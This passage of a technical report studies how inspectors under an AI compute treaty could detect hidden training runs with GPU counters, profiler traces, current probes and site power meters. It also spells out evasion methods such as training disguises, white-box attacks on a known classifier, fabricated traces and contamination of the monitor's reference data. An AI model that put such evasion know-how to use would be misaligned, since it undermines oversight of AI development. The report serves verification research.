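Confidential computing tightens this restriction. When NVIDIA introduced the mode on the H100, it described three settings. The counters work as usual when the mode is off, but the GPU disables them when it is on to prevent such leaks. A developer setting turns the counters back on but removes the security protections. An inspector might want confidential computing to protect the evidence from the machine's owner, but on the H100 it would remove the counters the inspector wants to read. Newer chips or drivers may differ, so an agreement would have to name exact versions, and someone would have to test which DCGM and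 NVML readings remain available on them.

### Adding up one minute

Suppose a trace covers one minute on the example GPU, which the inspected party has declared as a server. It lists 180 prefills of 4,096 tokens, which take 0.16 s each, and 1,440 decode steps, which take 20 ms each and serve 64 requests at a time. The GPU is therefore busy for 57.6 s. Each answer is about 512 tokens long, so a conversation averages 4,352 tokens in the cache during decoding.

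A prefill takes about 6.2 × 10¹³ operations, including attention, and a decode step takes 1.1 × 10¹². Adding them up gives:

180 × 6.2 × 10¹³ + 1,440 × 1.1 × 10¹² = 1.27 × 10¹⁶ operations

The H100 could do 5.93 × 10¹⁶ operations in a minute at its peak dense 16-bit rate, so its tensor cores should be active about 21% of the time.

For memory, each decode step reads 16 GB of weights and 36.5 GB of cache. A prefill also has to write and reread its intermediate results, and 50 GB is a reasonable guess for the total. The sum is:

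1,440 × 52.5 GB + 180 × 50 GB = 84.6 TB

The GPU could move 201 TB in a minute, so memory should be active for about 42% of the time.

The inspector can't calculate energy from the number of operations alone and would have to measure the power of each phase on the declared hardware. Suppose the GPU draws 650 W for prefill, 450 W for decode, 680 W for training and 120 W when idle. It should then use 32 kJ over the minute in the trace.

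Suppose the trace is false and the GPU served only half of those requests. For the other 28.8 s it ran the example training job at 400 TFLOP/s, and each 1.97-second step moved about 0.5 TB.

| Reading | Expected from the trace | With the hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor-core activity | 21–27% | 30–33% |
| Memory activity | 42% | 25% |
| Energy | 32 kJ | 36 kJ |

Memory activity changes the most. Decode keeps memory very busy, so replacing it with training lowers memory activity and raises tensor-core activity. Energy rises by only 12% because prefill and training draw similar amounts of power.

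### How much disagreement to allow

The upper figures for tensor-core activity allow for padding. The H100 adds rows of zeros to fill each group of 64, and the counters include those rows. Decode attention in the example model may have only four real queries in a group, so padding alone could raise the expected reading from 21% to 27%.

The state of the cache matters even more. Siavashi and colleagues found that, for the same layer, context length and batch size, a counter of compute activity could read about 97% in cold prefill and 9% in warm prefill. An inspector who counted all 4,096 tokens in a prompt when the server had already processed most of them would greatly overestimate the arithmetic required.

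The comparison also has to correct for clock speed. If the clock slows down, the same multiplication takes the same number of cycles but fills a larger share of the minute. Kurzynski and colleagues found that clock speed was the largest single reason their training job fell short of its theoretical speed. NVIDIA's OFU formula already includes this correction. The comparison also has to use the right number format, since a tensor core does twice as many 8-bit operations per cycle as 16-bit ones.

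After these corrections, the inspector could set the tolerance by running the declared server under observation for a few hundred separate minutes. Suppose the differences between measured and calculated memory activity have a standard deviation of 3% of the calculated value. A limit of three standard deviations would accept readings within 9% of the calculated value, or between about 38% and 46%. Replacing 1% of the minute's serving with training lowers the reading by about 0.36 percentage points, so the party could replace about 10% of the serving before the reading fell below the lower limit.

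That is too much, because 10% of a month's computing on the site with 10,000 H100s is 720,000 chip-hours. A banned run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 140,000 at the full 8-bit rate. Averaging over 100 minutes would reduce the random variation tenfold and bring the share that could be hidden down to about 1%. But it wouldn't reduce a constant error, such as one created by a party secretly training while the inspector set the tolerance.

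A cheat could also design the false trace to fit the counters. In the example with hidden training, a trace with 274 prefills and 687 decode steps would imply about the same tensor-core and memory activity as the real work, and nearly the right number of generated tokens. Only the prompt count would be wrong, with 184 more prompts than the server received. The text of those extra prompts would total about 3 MB, which is easy to invent and too small to show up clearly in a measurement of network traffic. Comparing totals therefore works best when the inspector has an independent record of requests.

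### Recognizing training from nine readings

Prefill and training can have similar totals, but their readings may change differently from second to second. In their June 2026 paper on zero-overhead telemetry, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used this difference to train a classifier. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft agreement that would need such a classifier.

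The researchers recorded nine NVML readings once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the CPU. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training (including 421 in disguise), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

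A program divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, variation and how regularly the power draw repeated. A random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees, then classified each window as training or not.

Rahman and Tajdari included changes over time because arithmetic intensity alone did not reliably distinguish training from other work. On an H100, they tested 286 non-training configurations, and 101 of them had an intensity within the range for training. Some of the language-model prefills matched training almost exactly.

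To develop the disguises, the researchers alternated between hiding training and improving the classifier over five rounds. They produced 20 families of disguise, which manipulated utilization, reduced memory use, imitated other work, mixed training with inference, or spread training over several GPUs. In the last round, they designed "white-box" disguises, for which the evader could examine the classifier's internals. To test each family, they trained a new classifier without any examples from that family.

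| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over the whole collection | 98.2% |
| Training windows recognized | 98.9% |
| Other windows wrongly flagged as training | 3.06% |
| Accuracy on ordinary work from a GPU model absent from the training data | Over 99% for each model |
| Unseen disguises, excluding white-box ones | 95.2% detected on average |
| Unseen disguises on several GPUs | 99.6–100% detected |
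| Unseen white-box disguises, training all weights | 87% detected |
| Unseen white-box disguises, training LoRA adapters | 43% detected |

The 95.2% average weights all 18 families equally, but a cheat would use whichever disguise worked best. The classifier caught only 59% of one family that manipulated utilization and required no knowledge of the classifier. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time.

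The multi-GPU results are the most encouraging, since a large training run needs many GPUs. However, the largest tests used eight GPUs in one machine, and all the disguises used PyTorch rather than custom kernels. The data also didn't include inference for many simultaneous users, which is what most declared GPUs would be doing, so the false alarm rate on a real server could be quite different from 3.06%.

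### False alarms in permitted work

If the 3.06% did apply, about 31 of every 1,000 windows of permitted work would raise a false alarm. One GPU has 2,880 half-minute windows in a day, so it would produce about 88 false alarms a day, and the 10,000-GPU site would produce about 880,000.

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common secret training is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 windows contain undisguised training. The classifier would flag all or nearly all 20, along with about 30 of the other 980, so only about two in five alarms would be correct. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

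An inspector could not investigate 880,000 alarms a day, but could use them to choose which traces to read. If training took up 0.1% of the site's GPU time, random sampling would need 2,995 windows for a 95% chance of including it, as calculated earlier. Training would make up about 3.1% of the flagged windows, so sampling 95 of those would give the same chance, or 215 if the classifier caught only 43% of the training. This assumes that the false alarms are spread evenly over permitted work, and that the site keeps recent traces, because the alarm comes after the window has ended.

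### A detector that both sides know

Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box case "a disaster scenario for governance", similar to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Under a treaty, no one would need to steal it, because both sides would insist on examining it before accepting its results. The white-box case is therefore the normal one to plan for, and the 98.2% figure is relevant mainly to parties that aren't trying to hide anything.

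The 43% is less worrying because it applies to LoRA, which would need trillions of tokens to reach the draft agreement's limit on the example model. Training all the weights is the greater concern, and the classifier still detected 87% of it. But both figures are averages over several variants, and a cheat with a copy of the classifier could test each variant and use the one most likely to evade detection.

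Retraining helps only until the cheat finds another disguise. Both sides would also have to approve each new version of the classifier, which could take months, while the cheat could start testing against it immediately. An agreement could instead publish the detector and keep only the sampling schedule secret.

The inspector could also rely on signs that are hard to hide. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is one, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass alone. But the ratio is per token, so a GPU that trains slowly can draw less power than one that serves quickly. To use the ratio, the inspector needs a reliable count of the tokens the server processed.

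Mixing training with enough other work to escape detection makes the training much slower. Rahman and Tajdari consider this uneconomic at the scale of frontier models. The cost and delay would deter a company with competitors more than it would deter a government that could pay for the extra chips and wait.

### Checking a model's size or its kernels

Two other systems use more detailed counters to answer narrower questions. The first is Wave, presented at the ASPLOS conference in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari report that it identified families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy, using 24 counters from Nsight Compute. The software that sept-usc published with the Wave paper checks whether a model is as large or as small as its owner claims. It doesn't include the test that identifies inference families, so the accuracy figure depends on Rahman and Tajdari's account.

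Wave looks for a model that would contradict the claim but still fit the counter readings. Suppose a cloud company runs a model with 8 billion weights and claims that it has at least 6 billion. Wave should find no model with fewer than 6 billion weights that fits. If the company claims at least 10 billion, Wave should find a model below that size that fits, which shows that the claim is unproven. The published tests use claims 25% below and 25% above the true size, on three types of GPU including the H100. They cover GPT-2, Llama and Qwen configurations and need only two generated tokens.

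Wave can also check a maximum size. The tests of this check include an evader who splits large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, but they cover only 14 cases based on a single small layer. Neither check is designed to detect training. An inspector could use the minimum-size check on a decode step to confirm that a server was running a model as large as the declared one, and the high overhead would matter little for two tokens.

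ShadowScope checks whether a kernel behaved as it did in an earlier, trusted run. It inserts a tiny marker kernel before and after each kernel it checks. The markers perform an unusual memory operation that shows up clearly in one counter, so the checking program can find where each kernel's readings begin and end. The program then compares the kernel's counts, such as instructions executed and data loaded, with those from the trusted run.

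Almusaddar and colleagues tested this on two NVIDIA GPUs against four kinds of attack, including one that overwrites a program's memory to change what its kernels do. Under controlled conditions, the method detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false alarm rate as low as 0%. They found the existing counters too slow and restrictive, so they also designed a version with the checks built into the GPU. That version slowed programs by 4.6% on average, but it requires new hardware.

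An inspector could list trusted kernels for a declared server and investigate any that didn't match. But the attacker in these tests is an outsider who can't alter the counters. The software version also can't read counters outside the program that contains it, so it would miss a training job in another process. The markers might be more useful on their own. If inspectors chose the markers' timing at random, the same pattern should appear in both the trace and the counters, which would help match the two records second by second.

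### Protecting the readings

Counter values, like traces, reach the inspector through software that the inspected party controls. The party could change the counter values to match a false trace, so a match proves little if both came from the same unprotected machine.

Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the readings are genuine. They list three protections that a real monitoring system would need.

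| Protection | How it would work | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant reading | The monitor gets values from verified firmware or a protected part of the GPU | The host changes a value before the monitor receives it |
| Authenticated transmission | The hardware signs each message and includes a fresh random number from the inspector | Someone substitutes readings from permitted work or replays old ones |
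| Secure boot of the monitor | The hardware verifies the monitoring program and its classifier before they start | The party installs a version that labels everything as inference |

All three are needed, because the result can't be trusted if the host can alter a reading before the GPU signs it, or if the party has replaced the classifier, even when the readings are genuine. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already prove which firmware they are running, but they don't protect telemetry's path through the host.

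Until they do, the inspector needs a measurement from outside the machine, such as a current probe or a power meter. Rahman and Tajdari tried this cheaply by connecting a desktop computer to a smart plug and running 49 workloads. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt that NVML reported corresponded to 0.97 W at the wall, with a typical error of 38 W. Some disguises made the CPU work much harder, which NVML doesn't measure. For these, the plug measured 180–230 W beyond the GPU's reported power, compared with 68–80 W for ordinary machine learning and scientific computing.

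## Using a witnessed trace as the reference for later monitoring

An external power meter keeps the readings away from the inspected party's software, but inspectors still have to know what pattern to expect. Scher and Thiergart propose recording that pattern during a visit. With temporary access to the code, inspectors would confirm that the machines are doing permitted work and, at the same time, record a physical signal such as power draw. After leaving, they would monitor only the signal and ask to see the code again if it stopped matching the recording.

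### Why record on the party's own machines

The inspectors could instead train a classifier on their own chips and use it to monitor the party's chips. But the party may use other model designs, other software or even custom chips, so its signals may look unlike the classifier's examples. It could also slow its training to look like inference. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training uses 40% of a chip's peak rate and inference uses 20%, so a party that slowed its training to 20% would match the average for inference but take twice as long to finish. A recorded signature is harder to match, because the training has to look like one particular job, such as a certain Llama model running in 8-bit numbers on 128 H100s.

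A visit also discloses less than permanent access to the code would. Scher and Thiergart expect power draw to depend little on what the prompts are about, so the party could run harmless prompts while inspectors watch and keep sensitive ones for later. Inspectors would still see the code, so they might have to live on site for a while and have only restricted contact with their home country. It is also unclear how they could be sure the code they read is the code that runs.

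Security researchers have used outside measurements in a similar way. *PowerAlert* (2017) describes a system that uses a measuring loop clamped around a processor's power cable to learn the machine's normal power states, then checks later readings against them. The system avoids the processor's own power readings because they pass through untrusted software.

### What a profiler trace could add

Scher and Thiergart get their labels by reading code and do not propose using profiler traces. Based on how traces work, they could supply more precise labels, but nobody appears to have tested this.

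Suppose inspectors record an H100's supply current for half an hour while it serves the example model. If they run a profiler at the same time, the trace lists when each prefill and decode step began and ended. They can then label the individual prefill and decode steps in the current recording instead of labeling the whole half hour "serving". Running bursts of matrix multiplication at random times would help them align the two records.

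The trace would also reveal training inside the serving process, because it would list the backward kernels. It could miss training in a second process on the same GPU, so inspectors would need a trustworthy list of every process running on it. They could also look for unexplained pauses in the serving kernels, because the two processes would have to share the GPU.

Profiling slows decode, so inspectors would need to record the current with the profiler on and with it off. While it is off, they would have to prevent hidden training by other means, such as installing a clean copy of the operating system.

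### Recognizing training from a GPU's supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp showed how much a current probe can distinguish without any reference from the monitored party. They clamped the probe around the auxiliary power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second. The recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle GPU. They recorded each model during inference, ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with gradient accumulation.

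The classifier first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. It uses 30 features that ignore the overall strength of the signal, such as the share of power in each frequency band. It reached 97% accuracy on unseen models, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that it still reached 95% when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold. Nearly all the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, so a much cheaper recorder might be enough.

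The optimizer update was the clearest mark of training, because the GPU draws less power during it than in the passes before and after. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but in the earlier example of gradient accumulation on eight GPUs, updates are 63 seconds apart, so a random five-second recording would include one only about 8% of the time. The inference recordings were also unusually narrow, since they contained only prefill-like forward passes and no decode.

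Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69% in the configurations they list. When the classifier was trained on examples of three disguises, it detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth was LoRA updates scattered among long stretches of inference, which it detected 48–88% of the time.

They recovered most of these cases by looking for the update itself:

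dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20 ms average of the current / median current)

A second test changes the label from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and most of the signal within it is at low frequencies. The test raised detection to at least 98%. The typical dip was 0.68, and the thresholds ranged from 0.32 to 0.47.

A large job could produce a much shallower dip. When eight GPUs share the example model's update, the update lasts 9.6 ms, less than half of the 20 ms averaging window. A dip that would otherwise measure 0.68 would then measure about 0.33, close to the lowest threshold. An inspector could use a shorter window, but would have to check whether that caused more false alarms.

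### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

Kimpson tested the signature proposal more directly, also on one H200, using a small model with 168 million weights. The 62 runs total 23.4 hours and include decode, prefill, idle time, undisguised training, and training disguised in five ways. One disguise alternates training with inference, and another runs them at the same time as separate processes.

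The monitor uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the reference data at random and gives a high score to any new window that is easy to separate from the rest. Kimpson fitted it to decode, prefill and idle time, but not to training. The alarm threshold is the score that 5% of windows in a further set of permitted recordings exceeded. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five successive windows score above the threshold. Windows last five seconds and start one second apart.

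The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every disguise. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the training began, and Kimpson counted these as detected.

Classifiers trained on other machines did worse than the signature monitor on the same GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two versions of theirs, one trained without disguises and one with them. The version trained without disguises completely missed one run in which training and inference shared the GPU. The other caught that run but labelled every window of permitted prefill as training. Kimpson's own classifier did nearly as well as the signature monitor, but it was trained on examples of training and permitted work from the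 monitored GPU. This supports Scher and Thiergart's case for collecting data on the party's machines.

False alarms could still be a problem at scale. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which would mean about 27,000 a day across 10,000 GPUs. That rate is uncertain because only half an hour of the test was decode. The monitor raised no false alarms in that half hour, but the result is consistent with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour during decode.

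An alarm means only that the GPU did something unlike its declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged training that discarded every weight update. An inspector would need other evidence, such as a trace from the same minutes, to find out what had happened.

### How a bad reference hides training

The table shows what happened when Kimpson changed the reference, which consists of the recordings used to fit the model and the recordings used to set the threshold.

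| Reference | Hidden training | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | No alarms on decode, one on idle time |
| Only decode in both parts | Detected, but often with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode in the model, decode and idle time in the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Complete, plus 18 windows of training in the threshold | One run with simultaneous inference missed entirely | Fewer flagged windows |

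If inspectors forget a permitted workload altogether, they will notice the mistake because the monitor will raise constant alarms. The third case is worse because the monitor raises no alarm during training. Its model was fitted only to decode, so idle time received high anomaly scores, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training.

Deliberately contaminating the threshold recordings takes very little time. The 18 windows in the last row total 90 seconds, compared with 28 minutes of permitted work in those recordings. The model itself is almost as easy to corrupt. When training workloads made up 7% of the recordings used to build it, or about four minutes in an hour, the monitor flagged none of the windows from another fine-tuning run.

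Inspectors therefore need to account for the whole recording, because a single random check of the trace would catch 90 seconds of training in half an hour only about 5% of the time. At 100 MB per second, a continuous half-hour trace of one GPU would take up 180 GB, which is manageable. With Nsight Systems' five-minute limit, inspectors might need several files. They could discard any current recorded in the gaps between files.

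Kimpson's test on known training exposed the third case, in which the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. With the 18 contaminated windows, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run. Inspectors should therefore test the monitor on training mixed with declared inference, which is what they most need to detect.

One visit may also be too short. When Kimpson made references from a few minutes of decode, they flagged 29% of decode on other days. The complete reference, made from recordings from several days, flagged only 0.6% of decode on the test day. Even then, the closest disguised run scored only slightly above the threshold, so a small change in the permitted work could matter.

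### One power meter for a whole site

Putting a probe on every GPU would be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether one meter on a facility's power supply could detect a large training run. They used simulated power data because facility measurements are mostly proprietary.

Many GPUs training together draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients, typically in a cycle of about one second. The cycle's frequency drifts as hardware heats up or a slow machine delays the rest. To follow it, the detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and searches for the slowly changing frequency with the highest score:

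score = (sum of contrasts − number of frequency steps) / number of frames

The contrast is the logarithm of the ratio of the signal's power at the chosen frequency to the median for that frame. Each 1/16 Hz change in that frequency between frames subtracts one point from the score. Training can still score well if its cycle drifts, but inference usually can't because its power draw is irregular.

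The detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so ordinary once-a-second telemetry would be too slow.

Of eight disguises, only large random changes in the amount of work per training step were effective. The best version hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but a day of monitoring still detected 87% of runs that used it, with false alarms on about 0.1% of days. This disguise didn't slow the GPUs, but in a test with a model of 30 million weights, training needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The increase for a large model is unknown.

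The method suits large jobs better than small ones. The detector searches for cycles that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times a second. With the earlier batch of 4.2 million tokens, 256 GPUs would complete a step about every two seconds, or 0.5 times a second, which is within that range. Eight GPUs would take about 63 seconds per step, which is far too slow. Batteries between the GPUs and the meter could also smooth out the cycle.

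Some permitted work, including batch inference and steady prefill on dedicated servers, has a rhythm similar to that of training. An agreement that allows small training runs would create more of these signals, and the detector's output doesn't show which run a signal came from. On a real site, the inspector would have to set the threshold using recordings known to contain no large training runs. Traces sampled across the site during those recordings could help confirm that there were none, though sampling could miss a run.

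### How much computation power readings can hide

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy used gives an inspector only a loose limit on the amount of computation, because the energy per operation varies so much. On an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules depending on the values being multiplied.

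Suppose declared 16-bit work uses a fraction *h* of the GPU's capacity. The party chooses cheap values, while the inspector has to allow for expensive ones. That leaves 1.09 picojoules per declared operation for hidden work, and a hidden 8-bit operation costs about 0.51. Uncertainty about the GPU's idle power adds room for another 0.26 of its capacity:

energy limit = h × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26 = 2.14h + 0.26

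The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. The A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so:

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

Both limits equal 1.16 when *h* is 0.42, so energy readings alone can't rule out hidden work amounting to 116% of the GPU's 16-bit capacity. This worst case combines the values most favourable to a cheat and may not be achievable, but the researchers did construct a schedule that hid at least 41%.

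If the inspector can re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit falls to 5.9% in the most restricted case. That may still be too high, because at the site with 10,000 H100s, 5.9% of a month's 16-bit capacity is 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the draft agreement's threshold for a banned run. The 5.9% figure is for the A100 and may not carry over exactly to the H100, but the comparison shows why an inspector shouldn't rely on energy totals alone.

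A witnessed trace could confirm the number formats and matrix sizes of the declared work, which would remove some of the uncertainty. It wouldn't record the values being multiplied, so it couldn't replace the re-run.

### Timing tests without a sensor

Timing tests are an option if the inspector can't attach a sensor. Besides the matrix and memory challenges described earlier, Monfared and colleagues used hash puzzles and delay functions. A hash puzzle makes the GPU try many inputs in parallel until one gives a small enough output. A delay function is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain.

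The inspector sends new random challenges at intervals, checks the answers and compares the average response time with a limit. An average above the limit suggests that the GPU was busy with something else or that the work was done elsewhere. Hash puzzles need many rounds because the time to find an answer depends on luck. For a simple puzzle, the average of 100 rounds would still have a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean.

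Like the earlier challenges, these tests don't identify the GPU's other work, and they use power and take time away from customers. A probe could make them more informative, because a large matrix challenge should visibly change the current on the GPU that answers it. If a correct answer arrived without that change, another GPU probably did the work. The reference would need to include the challenges, or they might set off the monitor.

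### Combining traces with outside measurements

| | Profiler trace | Probe on one GPU | Facility meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Individual kernels | Changes in current within milliseconds | Total power several times a second |
| Protection from the party | Weak, because its software handles the records | Strong, if it can't reach the probe | Strong, except against power smoothing |
| Main ambiguity | Whether the records are genuine and complete | Which undeclared work caused an alarm | Whether a regular load is training |
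| Access needed | Control of the recording software | Physical access to every monitored GPU | Physical access to the power supply |

The probe could also help expose an old trace submitted as a new one. If its current readings raise an alarm, the inspector could request the trace for those seconds from a buffer that the site keeps. If the party substituted a saved trace of genuine serving, the prefills in it would not line up with the changes in current. The party could try to invent a trace that fitted the current, but it would also have to explain why the current departed from the reference. Nobody has published a test of using the probe and traces together in this way.

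The reference becomes outdated when the party changes its software. Turning on speculative decoding, for example, would probably change the current. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access to the code again after any major change. A company that served many models and updated them often might have inspectors on site most of the time.

Neither current-probe study tested a job spread over several GPUs, and Kimpson did not test varied customer traffic or a party that adapted its disguise to the monitor. Both studies used the same type of GPU. A sensible next trial would monitor a multi-GPU server through several software updates while a separate team tried to hide training on it. A continuous trace would cover each reference recording.
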